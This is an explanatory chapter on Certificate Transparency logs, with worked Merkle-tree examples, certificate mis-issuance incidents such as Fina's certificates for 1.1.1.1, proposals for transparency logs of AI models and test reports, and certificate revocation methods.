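Browser makers can punish a CA only after somebody notices that it has signed a false certificate. In 2011 nobody outside DigiNotar had a list of the certificates it had signed. That year Google engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper began work on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record web certificates as CAs issue them.

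The first draft of *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012) set out the main cryptographic proofs. Google opened the first log in March 2013, and Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) published the full specification under the same title that June. Chrome began requiring logging for extended validation certificates in 2015 and for all new certificates in April 2018. Firefox followed on desktop computers only in February 2025.

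The logs give a domain's owner a way to find out that a CA has signed a false certificate for the domain, but they don't stop the CA from signing it.

### A log of eight certificates

Readers need to be able to check a log without trusting whoever runs it. Certificate Transparency uses a Merkle tree, which condenses the whole log into one hash. Readers can compare hashes instead of downloading and comparing full copies of the log, which would be impractical with billions of entries.

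Real logs use SHA-256, which is too laborious to compute by hand, so this example uses two-digit numbers. Suppose that a log holds eight certificates with the fingerprints 12, 45, 83, 27, 60, 91, 38 and 74. To join a left-hand number x to a right-hand number y, compute

3x + 7y + 1

and keep the last two digits. Joining 12 and 45 gives 36 + 315 + 1 = 352, which becomes 52. Joining each pair of neighbours in this way leaves four numbers, then two, then one.

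```
                93
        30              86
    52      39      18      33
  12  45  83  27  60  91  38  74
```

The number at the top, 93, is the root hash of the tree. It depends on every entry, so changing the third fingerprint from 83 to 84 would change the root to 56. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, and this signed summary is called the tree head.

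Now suppose that someone who has the signed root wants to confirm that the third certificate is in the log. The operator sends three numbers, 27, 52 and 86. The reader computes the certificate's own fingerprint, 83, and joins upwards:

- 83 and 27 give 39.
- 52 and 39 give 30.
- 30 and 86 give 93.

The result matches the signed root, so the certificate is in the log, and the reader did not need to see the other seven. A cheat could easily invent numbers that lead to 93 with this toy arithmetic, but nobody knows a practical way to do the same with SHA-256. Real logs also put one byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a different byte in front of two hashes before joining them, so that nobody can pass off a joined pair as a certificate.

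The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level halves the number of items. For a log of eight (2³) entries, the proof has three hashes. A billion is slightly less than 2³⁰, so the proof for a log of a billion certificates has about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof.

### Showing that a log has only grown

A log operator could delete an embarrassing entry and sign a new root. This would be detected because the operator could not produce a valid consistency proof, which shows that the new log contains everything in the old one, in the same order.

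Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had six entries. Joining the first four gave 30 and joining the next two gave 18, so the root was 17 (3 × 30 + 7 × 18 + 1 = 217). The log now has eight entries, and its root is 93. The operator sends the reader 30, 18 and 33. The reader joins 30 and 18 to get the old root, 17. The reader then joins 18 and 33 to get 86, and joins 30 and 86 to get the new root, 93.

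Both calculations used the same 30 and 18, so the first six entries have not changed. If the operator had replaced the second certificate, the 30 would be different, and with a real hash function the operator could not find numbers that produce both roots. A consistency proof for a log of a billion entries has at most 31 hashes.

### The promise inside a certificate

Browsers check a signed promise that comes with the certificate, because requesting proof from a log each time they open a site would slow the connection and reveal to the log's operator which sites people visit.

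Before a CA issues a certificate, it sends a precertificate to several logs. This is a near-copy of the certificate with a marker that makes browsers refuse it. Each log checks that the precertificate chains to a root it recognises, which keeps out spam, and stores the whole chain so that the CA can't later avoid blame. The log immediately returns a signed timestamp, which commits it to adding the entry within a fixed period (24 hours for older logs). The CA puts these timestamps into the final certificate, and the browser verifies them with the logs' public keys.

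Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lasting one. The logs must have at least two different operators. Chrome rejects any publicly trusted certificate that doesn't meet these requirements. An intruder like DigiNotar's, who would otherwise keep a false certificate out of the logs, therefore has to publish it before using it against Chrome.

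Under that policy, a CA can leave a certificate unlogged without breaking a rule, but the certificate won't work in Chrome. Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's stricter *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required CAs to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate itself. The policy only recommends logging the final certificates too, although DigiCert (2026) told its customers that Chrome requires it.

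If a copy of Chrome has not received a new list of logs for 70 days, it stops requiring certificates to be logged, because it might otherwise reject good certificates recorded in logs that opened in the meantime. Someone who kept a computer from updating for that long could therefore use an unlogged certificate against it.

### Operators, monitors and witnesses

The log operator's job is to record certificates faithfully, whether or not they are proper. A log may accept expired or revoked certificates.

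Monitors look for false certificates. A monitor fetches the latest tree head, verifies the signature, downloads the new entries and confirms that they produce the signed root. It then searches them for the domain names it is set to watch. A large company may run its own monitor, while smaller ones usually subscribe to a service that emails them when a certificate for their domain appears.

A witness checks only that everybody sees the same log. It stores the last tree head it accepted, requires a consistency proof for the next one, and signs the new tree head if the proof is valid. Because it doesn't store or read certificates, it is cheap to run but can't detect false ones.

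Witnesses are useful because an operator could keep two versions of a log. Suppose the eighth certificate in the example, with fingerprint 74, is a false one for example.org, and the operator is helping the attacker. The operator sends the victims' software the root 93, but sends example.org's monitor a version of the log in which the eighth certificate is harmless and has the fingerprint 20. In that version, 38 and 20 give 55, 18 and 55 give 40, and 30 and 40 give the root 71. Both roots have valid signatures, and every proof works for the reader who receives it, so the monitor finds nothing wrong.

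If the two readers compare their roots, they have the operator's signature on two different roots for a log of eight entries, which is proof of cheating that they can show to anyone. No later root can be consistent with both histories, so to avoid being caught, the operator would have to stop the two groups of readers from comparing roots for as long as the log existed.

Laurie and colleagues expected log readers to exchange tree heads, a practice they called gossip. They left the method to a later document, but no common method caught on. Browser makers now do some of the checking. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a program that checks whether logs are available, include the certificates their operators promised to include, and remain consistent.

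Witnesses make the comparison automatic. If software accepts a root only when three of five witnesses have signed it, two conflicting roots need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both. If the software requires k signatures from n witnesses, at least 2k − n witnesses must cheat or malfunction before an operator can show two histories. Requiring four of five raises that number to three, but then two offline witnesses are enough to stop the software from accepting the log's new roots. Today's browsers don't require witness signatures on web logs.

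### What the logs have caught

On 14 September 2015 Symantec's Thawte brand issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs within days. Symantec at first admitted to 23 improper test certificates, but after Google searched further, the total for other people's domains reached 187. In 2016 Facebook's monitor detected two Let's Encrypt certificates for subdomains of fb.com. A hosting contractor had ordered them without telling the security team, and Facebook had them revoked within hours. The monitor would have raised the same alert if an attacker had obtained the certificates.

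Other certificates sat in the logs for months. In January 2017, Andrew Ayer found more bad Symantec certificates, including some for example.com that dated from the previous July. Ayer doesn't own the domain, and the organisation that does had not raised an alarm.

Google could not guarantee that it had found every victim of the September 2026 registry hijacks, even with the logs (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains*). The absence of log entries can also be informative, as with eMudhra's unused keys.

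### Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public DNS service at the internet address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up websites. Some of these devices encrypt their lookups and check the service's certificate before sending them. The certificate has to contain the address itself, because a device can't look up a name until it has reached a DNS service. An attacker with a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 who could divert a device's traffic could read its lookups and send back false answers.

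Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists twelve one-year certificates that Fina, the Croatian CA, issued for the address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina revoked five within about half an hour, but the other seven lasted longer.

| Issued | Revoked | Days in force |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 42 |
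| 4 October 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 33 |
| 15 October 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 22 |
| 24 May 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 102 |
| 28 June 2025 | 18 July 2025 | 19 |
| 18 July 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 48 |
| 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 9 |

There were about 144 days on which at least one of the certificates was in force. Fina had submitted them to the logs, so anyone who searched for 1.1.1.1 could have found them. The first public report, a post on the discussion site Hacker News, came on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued.

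Cloudflare was slow to respond even then. Its staff misjudged two reports sent to its channel for security problems on 2 and 3 September. Later on 3 September the team noticed a report on a public mailing list, and it declared an incident about an hour afterwards. Youfu Zhang's report to Mozilla's discussion list that day identified three certificates that were still valid. Fina revoked them the next morning, about 18 hours after Cloudflare first contacted it.

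The delay is striking because Cloudflare operates logs and offers a monitoring service to its customers. Cloudflare gives three reasons why its alerts failed. Its system did not send alerts for certificates that named an IP address instead of a domain. It had too many domains and certificates for staff to review every alert by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Because of the noise, it had not switched on alerts for all of its domains.

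According to *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates* (Perincic), Fina's explanation on Mozilla's public tracker, staff testing the live system entered addresses that did not belong to Fina. The total is 13 certificates because it includes one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. Fina's published rules had allowed internal test certificates since 2019, and its regular checks had sampled only customers' certificates. Employee turnover had left the testing procedure incomplete.

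Within two days of Zhang's report, outsiders searching public certificate data had found more bad Fina certificates, including some for private network addresses such as 10.1.134.20 and some for names with spaces in them, which are not valid domain names. Linting, an automatic check of a certificate's format before it is issued, should have caught these, but Fina was not doing any. Linting probably would not have caught the certificates for 1.1.1.1, because that is a well-formed public address.

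Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina says the private keys never left its control and that it destroyed them, but Cloudflare can't verify this. Fina was on Microsoft's list and an EU list, but Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not trust it by default.

Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Most DNS software accepts certificates that aren't in a log, so certificates that Fina had kept out of the logs would still have worked for an attacker. When someone asked on the tracker, Fina disclosed 33 valid certificates that it had not logged, all of a type used for payment services.

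### Failures, volume and privacy

A log may be unable to recover from even a small error in its hash tree. In 2021 a single wrong bit, probably caused by a hardware fault, led one of DigiCert's logs to sign a root that did not match its entries. DigiCert could not correct the error without contradicting its own signature, so the log stopped accepting certificates. In 2020, intruders reached the signing key of another DigiCert log through a flaw in server-management software, and DigiCert shut that log down.

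Logs sometimes can't keep up with submissions. In *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*, Valsorda (2026) reports that submissions to the Tuscolo log rose from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400 after someone began copying certificates into it from elsewhere. A day later, a poorly tuned database fell behind, and the log rejected most submissions for 30 minutes. It lost none of the certificates it had accepted.

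Chrome expects each log to be available 99% of the time, which allows more than three and a half days of downtime a year. Because a certificate needs promises from at least two operators, CAs need several working logs to choose from. In *Chrome removes one Google log requirement from CT policy*, Hardenize welcomed Chrome's 2022 decision to stop requiring a promise from a Google log, but cautioned that the system needed more operators to become resilient in practice.

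Power over the logs is still concentrated. Mozilla accepts the logs on Chrome's list and tells log operators to apply through Google's programme. Google therefore decides, in effect, which logs both browsers accept, though Apple keeps a separate list.

The logs are growing quickly. In late 2026 ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search*, a commercial service, counted 127.4 billion entries for 30.1 billion certificates, or about four entries each, because CAs send each certificate to several logs. Inclusion proofs stay short as logs grow, and a proof from a single tree holding all those entries would need only 37 hashes. But a monitor has to read every new entry, so its workload grows with the volume. The maximum lifetime of a web certificate will fall to 47 days in March 2029, after which a site will need at least eight certificates a year.

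These costs push monitoring towards a few services. During the Fina incident, even Cloudflare relied on crt.sh, a free search site run by the CA Sectigo.

Public logs also reveal host names that their owners would prefer to hide. ctlogs.dev lets anyone search 6.8 billion host names, including ones that no longer exist. A certificate for `new-product.example.org` can reveal a planned launch, and one for `payroll.example.org` can help an intruder find a target. Until June 2026, DigiCert let customers keep certificates out of the logs, although browsers showed warnings for unlogged certificates. It now directs those customers to private certificates, which only devices set up to trust them will accept. A site can also hide its subdomains by using a wildcard certificate for `*.example.org`, but then anyone who steals its key can impersonate all of them.

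### Newer log designs

Older logs calculate proofs on request, which keeps a server busy and requires a large database. Static logs, which Chrome began to accept in 2025, split the tree into small files, called tiles, that never change once they are full. Any ordinary web server can host these files, and readers assemble the proofs themselves. Google Chrome's *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* requires static logs to add each certificate within a minute, while older logs can take up to 24 hours. The shorter delay gives an attacker much less time to use a certificate before monitors can see it.

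Chrome at first required each certificate to also have a promise from an older log, in case the new software failed or monitors could not read its logs. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025) proposed in *Discussion* that Chrome drop this rule, and gave mid-March 2026 as the earliest date when certificates could safely omit the older log's promise. At the time, three operators ran Chrome-approved static logs, using two different programs. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt would close its older logs and write only to static ones.

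Merkle Tree Certificates combine the certificate with the log, mainly because post-quantum signatures are large. Opening a secure website typically involves five signatures, two of them from logs. At ML-DSA's middle strength, all five would take up about 16,500 bytes. In the new design, a CA puts everything it issues into a tree and signs the root, so a certificate can consist mainly of an inclusion proof. For a tree of ten million certificates, the proof is 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

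Ristić (2026) explains in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* that a site will receive one kind of certificate immediately and a faster kind a couple of hours later. The faster kind works only if the browser has already downloaded the root. Google plans to have the system in production by the end of 2027. A CA could then no longer issue a working certificate without logging it, because an unlogged certificate would have no proof. Independent servers would also sign the roots, much as witnesses do, but somebody would still have to read the entries.

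### When logging works

Logging has worked best on the web where software refuses unlogged certificates. Voluntary logging catches careless issuers like Fina but not attackers, who have good reason not to log their certificates. Coverage also has to be close to complete, because an owner who searches the logs and finds nothing suspicious learns fairly little if an attacker can still use one certificate in ten without logging it.

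Enforcement took a long time even though a few powerful browser makers backed it. Chrome began requiring all new certificates to be logged five years after the first log appeared, and Firefox took almost seven more. Software that doesn't enforce the requirement, such as most DNS software, gets only the protection CAs choose to provide.

Wrong entries must also be easy to identify. A domain's owner can compare the log with a list of the certificates it ordered and investigate any that aren't on the list. This is especially simple for Google, which gets nearly all its certificates from its own CA, so one from any other CA stands out. It is harder for large organisations with many suppliers. If a company orders 10,000 certificates a day and its software can match 99.9% of the log entries to an order, staff still have ten entries to investigate every day. Nearly all of them will be harmless,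 and after a few months staff may stop looking carefully. Cloudflare's filters had a similar problem.

Finally, someone needs a reason to check the logs. A bank has a strong reason, because its customers could lose money to a false site, and it can tell at once whether it ordered a certificate for its own name. Google advises owners to monitor all their domains, presumably including those they seldom use. Domains that nobody owns get no such attention. Several of Fina's test certificates covered `test1.hr`, which appears never to have been registered, and people noticed them because they also listed a Cloudflare IP address.

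## Using transparency logs for AI models

Engineers have built or designed several logs for AI models on the same principles as the web's certificate logs. Sigstore's log holds signatures on finished files, while a research system called Atlas records each step of a model's production. A design from the internet's main standards body accepts any signed statement, and Apple's log lists the software on its AI servers.

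### Signatures on finished files

Rekor is the public log in which Sigstore records signatures made with a login. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* how a model's signature gets there. After signing the manifest, the publisher's program sends Rekor the hash, the signature and the short-lived certificate that names the publisher's account. Rekor adds them as a new entry and returns an inclusion proof. The program puts the proof, signature and certificate in a small file, which the publisher uploads with the model. A user's software can then check everything offline.

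Logging adds almost no time to signing a model. Meiklejohn and colleagues signed several large models on a powerful server. For Llama 3.1 405B, whose repository takes up 2,276 gigabytes, hashing took about 32 minutes, and the remaining steps, mainly the exchange with the Rekor log, took 0.6 seconds. Users also have to hash the files, but checking the signature and the proof adds only about six milliseconds.

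The log's operators have since redesigned it to store its tree in small static files, as newer web certificate logs do. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* cites lower running costs and simpler maintenance as the reasons. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* adds that the design includes witnesses, which make it harder for an operator to show different histories to different readers.

Anyone can monitor Rekor with a free program called rekor-monitor. Trail of Bits, a security company that helped prepare the program for everyday use, describes it in *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025). The program checks that old entries have not changed and searches new entries for a chosen identity, such as a developer's account or build system. A developer who monitors their own account gets an alert if a thief uses it to sign a model.

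A lookalike account such as `example-lab` would not trigger that alert, because its certificates correctly name the impostor's own account.

### Each step of a model's production

Rekor's entry for a model describes the finished files. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes recording how the files were made. For example, if a hospital's supplier used a rented data centre to fine-tune a public model on medical notes and then compressed the result, Atlas would record both steps.

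1. A program in the data centre, called the attestation client, hashes the public model and the notes. A verification service compares these hashes with known good values in the log.
2. The training runs inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed computer memory described earlier, while the client records the settings and operations.
3. The client signs a record with a key generated by the hardware. The record lists the hashes of everything that went in and came out, and includes the hash of each input's own earlier record.
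4. The log, a modified version of Rekor, checks the signature and stores the record.

The compression step produces a similar record containing the hash of the fine-tuning record. The hospital's verifier starts from the compressed file and checks who signed its record, whether the hashes match and whether the hardware evidence is valid. It then follows the chain back as far as the hospital's policy requires. If the data centre had replaced the notes with doctored ones, the first comparison would have failed.

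In preliminary tests, Atlas lengthened training by less than 8%, which would add at most about two and a half days to a 30-day run, and storing earlier results cut verification time by up to half. But Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning two models, BERT (a small language model from 2018) and one that ranks search results. They also describe integrating attestation for graphics processors as an unsolved problem, so their figures are weak evidence of how Atlas would perform when training a frontier model on thousands of these chips.

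Spoczynski and colleagues design Atlas to resist dishonest data centres, hubs and developers, but they assume that the log's operator, the verifiers and the users are honest. An evaluator worried that the log's operator might favour one developer would still need witnesses.

### Statements of any kind

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. It describes a general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). They wrote it with software in mind, but it allows statements about any product.

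An issuer, such as an evaluator with a test report, signs the report together with a header that names the issuer and the report's subject. The issuer sends this signed statement to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service verifies the signature, applies its admission rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log. The issuer attaches the receipt to the report so that a relying party can check both offline. An issuer can also register the same report with several services and attach all their receipts.

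In SCITT, the admission rules are entries in the log, and the operator must keep enough information for an auditor to repeat each admission check. An operator therefore can't secretly relax the rules for a favoured developer. An issuer who learns that a product's quality has changed should register a new statement under the same issuer and subject, so that readers can find the old and new versions together.

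Admission to the log doesn't mean that anyone has read the report. The service may log the report without inspecting its contents, which the issuer may even have encrypted.

The architecture is finished, but its uses for AI are mostly proposals. In November 2026, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed 39 related drafts and a specification for communicating with the logs that was still awaiting publication. The related drafts include proposals to record evaluation criteria before a test, keep a log that holds only hashes, and link a released model's weights to the model a machine is running. Anyone may post such a draft, and the working group has not adopted any of these three.

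### The software on Apple's servers

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records a hash of every software release for these servers in an append-only log. Each server's hardware signs a statement of the software it is running. Before sending a request, the phone checks that this software is in the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. Apple promised to publish each release within 90 days so outside researchers could look for flaws.

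Of the four designs, Apple's has the strictest enforcement, because a server running unlogged software receives nothing it can read. Apple could arrange this because it makes the phone, the server and the log. This control is a weakness if the threat is inside Apple, because someone who can approve and log a malicious release might have up to 90 days before outsiders could examine it. Researchers can study whether the logged software keeps users' data, but a log entry doesn't show whether the model's answers are accurate.

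### Who would refuse an unlogged model

Software that verifies Sigstore signatures rejects any signature without a valid proof from Rekor, Sigstore's public log. However, the OMS format also allows signatures that need no log entry. NVIDIA uses these, as does IBM for its newest Granite models, and both companies are among the best-known signers of models.

An attacker can bypass Rekor even more easily by supplying no signature, because most software for downloading and running models would load the files anyway. A rule against unlogged models can work only once that software refuses unsigned ones.

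Model hubs are a practical place to start. CoSAI suggests that they could reject models with invalid or incomplete signatures, or with files that the manifest doesn't list. A hub could also require a log entry during this check, and it could create the entry itself when it signs an upload, so model authors would have no extra work.

Test reports are harder, because people usually read them rather than software. A buyer could state in a contract that it will disregard any report without a receipt. For a model offered only as an online service, the buyer would also need evidence that the provider is running the model described in the report. Apple's phones make a similar check before each request, but most customers reach AI services through a web page or program that doesn't.

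### Who would read the entries

Developers have good reason to watch the log for entries under their own names. A company that publishes five models a year can compare every entry under its account with its release calendar, which is much easier than what Cloudflare had to do with its thousands of certificates. Small developers may not bother. In December 2025 they could run rekor-monitor as a scheduled job on GitHub, but Trail of Bits described a hosted service that would email them as only a possible next step. A hub could offer such emails to everyone who uploads a model.

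On the web, a false certificate harms the domain's owner, so the owner wants to find it. But an AI developer that swaps a poor test report for a flattering one will not report its own log entry. Customers, rival developers, evaluators, journalists or regulators therefore have to monitor the log, and each may expect someone else to do it.

SCITT doesn't solve this problem, because Birkholz and colleagues leave open how readers learn of new statements. Researchers also often leave out monitors. Gan and Ghodsi, for example, omit them from the description of their signature checker to keep it simple. Hardman's *Where Trust Bottoms Out* cites research that found large differences in how actively web monitors inspect logs and how reliably they notice anomalies.

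### Which entries an outsider can check

Outsiders can fully check some claims about a model, and the best example is how it was compressed. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a list of everything that went into the compression, including the original weights, the recipe, the calibration data and the build environment. Anyone can then repeat the compression and compare hashes. This works only if honest compression from the same inputs always produces the same file. A single compiler setting achieved this on every platform they tested, and it worsened the model's ability to predict text by only 0.06%. If these lists were in a transparency log, a monitor could repeat a random sample of compressions and report any that failed to match. The monitor would not detect sabotage in the original weights, because an honest compression of a sabotaged model would also match.

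Repeating a training run is rarely practical, so outsiders must rely on hardware evidence like that in Atlas. To repeat a behavioural test, they need the questions, money for computing, and either the model's weights or access to the service. A broad claim such as "this model is safe" contains nothing definite for a monitor to compare.

The table sets out what a careful reader could find in a log that is working properly.

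| What happened | What the reader finds |
|---|---|
| A thief signed a model under a developer's name | An entry that the developer doesn't recognise |
| A developer gave one customer a different version | Two hashes for the same name and version |
| A developer backdated a test report | An entry made later than the date on the report |
| A developer replaced a test report | Two reports on the same model and test |
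| A developer logged a false report | One ordinary entry |
| A developer left a model out | No entry, and no sign that one is missing |

The second row depends on what the entries contain. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that logging assures users they are getting the same version of a model as everyone else. The Go programming language has a log that does this for software by recording a fixed hash for each version of each package. If a log of models holds only account names and hashes, a reader who sees two hashes from one developer can't tell a routine update from a copy doctored for one customer. The log therefore needs a rule that each name and version has exactly one hash.

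For the case in the last row, a reader can sometimes compare the log with another list. For example, a monitor could go through a hub's catalogue and report every model without a log entry. But models that a company uses only internally are in no public catalogue, so this comparison can't show that they are missing from the log.

### A test report that changed

Suppose a developer called Example Lab gives a model 300 dangerous requests, and the model complies with 12. On 3 March, the developer signs a report of this result and registers it in a transparency log. The log entry lists Example Lab as the issuer and the model and test as the subject, and it contains the report's hash. A customer saves a copy of the report with its receipt.

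Later the developer wants a better number, so it runs the test nine more times and keeps the best run. If the model's true rate of compliance is 4%, the results will vary around 12 with a standard deviation of

√(300 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 3.4.

The best of ten runs will typically have about seven failures, although the model hasn't changed. On 17 March the developer replaces the report on its website with one that gives seven failures and is still dated 3 March.

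The old receipt doesn't match the new report, because the hashes differ. If the developer persuaded the log's operator to delete the first entry, the next consistency proof would fail. The developer therefore registers the new report, and the log records the date as 17 March. A consumer group's monitor, which watches for entries from Example Lab, finds two for the same model and test, and alerts the group. The group obtains the customer's copy, confirms its hash matches the first entry, and asks the developer why the result improved and why the new report has the old date.

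The new result could have an innocent explanation, such as a mistake in the scoring program. Readers can't tell from the log whether it does, but the log prevents the developer from denying that the first report existed. The monitor watches everything from Example Lab. If it watched only one subject, the developer could have avoided detection by registering the new report under a slightly different test name.

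If the model still complies with 12 requests on 3 March, but the developer writes "seven" in the first report and never changes it, the monitor sends no alert. The signature is valid, the receipt matches, and every witness has seen the same log. The monitor finds a single entry from the expected issuer and has nothing to compare it with.

Even a second tester might not be able to prove the report false. A model with a true failure rate of 4% would fail seven times or fewer in about one in 12 honest runs, so 12 failures in a repeat test would only be grounds for suspicion. An employee could expose the lie by leaking the original answers, as could an auditor with the power to demand them. The log entry would then be useful evidence of what the developer had claimed, and when.

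### The case for logs

Meiklejohn and colleagues start from attacks that have already happened. People have uploaded malware disguised as models and impersonated well-known organisations, and in 2023 researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, some of which would have let a thief upload models under other people's names. Security engineers have failed for decades to prevent similar attacks on ordinary software, so Meiklejohn and colleagues want to make attacks on models detectable, using simple existing tools that model hubs can switch on for everyone.

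Google likewise emphasises that anyone can audit a public log for signatures on malicious files. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates the benefit of logging by presenting it as a way to stop a dishonest employee from releasing a model under the company's signature. An insider who controls the signing workflow can still release a model, and the log helps only if someone at the company is watching it.

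Birkholz and colleagues also argue that issuers will review a statement more carefully before signing if they know they can't hide it later. This deterrent effect seems the best reason to log test reports, since nobody will check them all. Its strength depends on how likely a false report is to be discovered eventually.

### Objections and replies

A developer worried that a public log would expose trade secrets can use SCITT to sign a hash of a document and keep the document private. If the contents are easy to guess, however, a rival could work them out from the hash. In the example there are only 301 possible results, from 0 to 300, so a rival could hash each one and see which matched. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, and the developer can reveal the number later along with the result. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who compares the log with related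 databases might still work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded things. A developer could hide some of this by registering its statements in weekly batches, though this would make the dates less precise.

Training data is even more sensitive. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a cryptographic commitment to a dataset that would let a developer prove to a novelist whether a particular book was in it, without revealing anything else. But the commitment doesn't show that the developer trained the model on that dataset alone. Methods for proving how a model was trained exist, but nobody has made them practical for large models.

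If the log holds only hashes to keep reports secret, a monitor can detect that a report has changed but can't read either version. Approved auditors would therefore need access to the documents.

Another objection is that logs give people false reassurance. Hardman argues that the web's logs shifted trust rather than removing it, because users now depend on log operators and monitors as well as CAs and browser makers. Hardman favours a rival identity system, KERI, in which a name is computed from its owner's first key and needs no CA. That might make it harder to sign under a stolen name, but it would not stop a genuine developer from publishing a false report. A better remedy is to show buyers who made the claim, with a line such as "Example Lab reported 12 failures in 300 on 3 March". A badge marked "logged" suggests that someone approved the contents.

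A log of accurate reports can also mislead if developers register only their good results. Carro, Burnell and colleagues note in *PREP-Eval* that leading developers' reports on their own models don't reveal whether the developers left out other tests they ran. They propose that evaluators register a plan before testing and later explain any departures from it. A log is well suited to recording these plans. Example Lab would first register the model's hash, the test, the number of runs and a date for the results. If no result appeared by that date, a monitor could report it missing, which it couldn't do if the log held only finished reports.

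Medicine offers some evidence that registration works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large US government-funded trials on preventing or treating heart disease. Of the trials published before 2000, when registration became the norm, 57% reported a significant benefit, compared with 8% of later ones. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole difference. Reporting rules are also often broken when nobody enforces them. A 2020 study in *The Lancet* found that only 41% of trials covered by a US reporting law posted their results within the one-year deadline.

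Preregistration is easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A developer can run a test privately overnight and register the plan once it likes the result, while a drug company can't easily run a secret trial on thousands of patients. An outside tester can prevent much of this by keeping the questions secret until the registered run.

The shortage of monitors looks easier to fix, at least technically. If 1,000 developers each registered 50 statements a year, a monitor would read about 140 new entries a day, whereas the web's logs hold more than 127 billion in total. An ordinary computer could sort the entries by developer, model and test. Paying people to investigate the alerts would cost more, but large buyers could share the expense.

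The hardest objection to answer is that enforcement is weak, because a thief would skip a voluntary log, as on the web. Supporters can reply that the web's logs exposed false Symantec certificates years before Chrome required logging for every new certificate. A hub could likewise log every upload from the start, mark unlogged models for a year or two, and then refuse to serve them. Refusal would come sooner for test reports if a few large buyers wrote into their contracts that they would reject unlogged ones, because a developer that wanted their business would have to register its test plans and results.

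## Withdrawing a certificate that is wrong or out of date

Someone who finds a false certificate in a log still has to get other people's software to reject it. A CA can revoke a certificate, declaring it invalid before it expires, in moments. For most of the web's history, though, browsers had no dependable way to check whether a certificate had been revoked. The industry has come to rely more on shorter certificate lifetimes.

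### Revocation lists and live queries

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL). A CA publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates it has withdrawn, and the browser downloads the list and checks whether the site's certificate is on it. When Yabing Liu and colleagues measured these lists in 2015, the median certificate's list was 51 kilobytes, but the largest was 76 megabytes, far too large to download before opening a page. Lists can also grow suddenly. In 2014 the Heartbleed bug exposed private keys on many web servers, and the share of certificates revoked rose from 1% to 11%. Cloudflare estimated that sending out the lists of one CA, GlobalSign, could have cost $400,000 in bandwidth.

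With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asks the CA about a single certificate and gets a short signed answer. Each query tells the CA which site the user is about to visit. Browsers usually sent the queries unencrypted, so others on the network could read them too. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) reports that the queries also delayed connections by a median of 100 milliseconds.

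A 2018 measurement found that 1.7% of OCSP queries failed at the network level and about 2% more returned unusable answers. A browser that insisted on a valid answer would have rejected the certificate after about one query in 27, and anyone who took a CA's OCSP server offline could have made the sites of all that CA's customers unreachable. Browsers therefore accepted the certificate if they got no answer, which engineers call failing soft.

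Failing soft gives no protection against an attacker who can block the query. Suppose a thief has copied a bank's private key and the bank has had its certificate revoked. To use the key, the thief must get between a customer and the bank, for example by running the Wi-Fi in a café. The customer's browser connects to the thief's machine, receives the revoked certificate and sends a query to the CA. The query goes through the same Wi-Fi, so the thief discards it. The browser gets no reply and opens the false site without a warning.

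In 2012 Adam Langley of Chrome compared these revocation checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. They work only when nobody interferes with them, so they mostly block honest sites that haven't installed a new certificate.

In a partial remedy called stapling, the website fetches the CA's signed answer and sends it with the certificate. This removes the delay and the privacy problem, but a thief can leave the answer out. A certificate can include an instruction to reject it if the stapled answer is missing, but in 2018 Firefox was the only browser that followed this instruction.

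### Lists sent to browsers in advance

Browser makers can avoid last-minute queries by sending users a list of revoked certificates beforehand. Chrome's lists, called CRLSets, took up about 600 kilobytes in August 2025 and, by Mozilla's count, held 35,000 of the web's four million revocations, or about 1%. Mozilla's OneCRL mainly lists revoked intermediate certificates, where one entry can disable thousands of certificates. These short lists suit emergencies such as eMudhra's weak keys, but they leave out nearly all revoked website certificates.

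CRLite, which Mozilla turned on for all desktop users in Firefox 137, covers every revoked certificate that appears in the transparency logs. Firefox downloads a filter, a compact table that matches all of these certificates but also matches some good ones by accident. Because the logs list the good certificates too, Mozilla can work out in advance which ones will match, and it supplies a second filter to tell them apart from the revoked ones.

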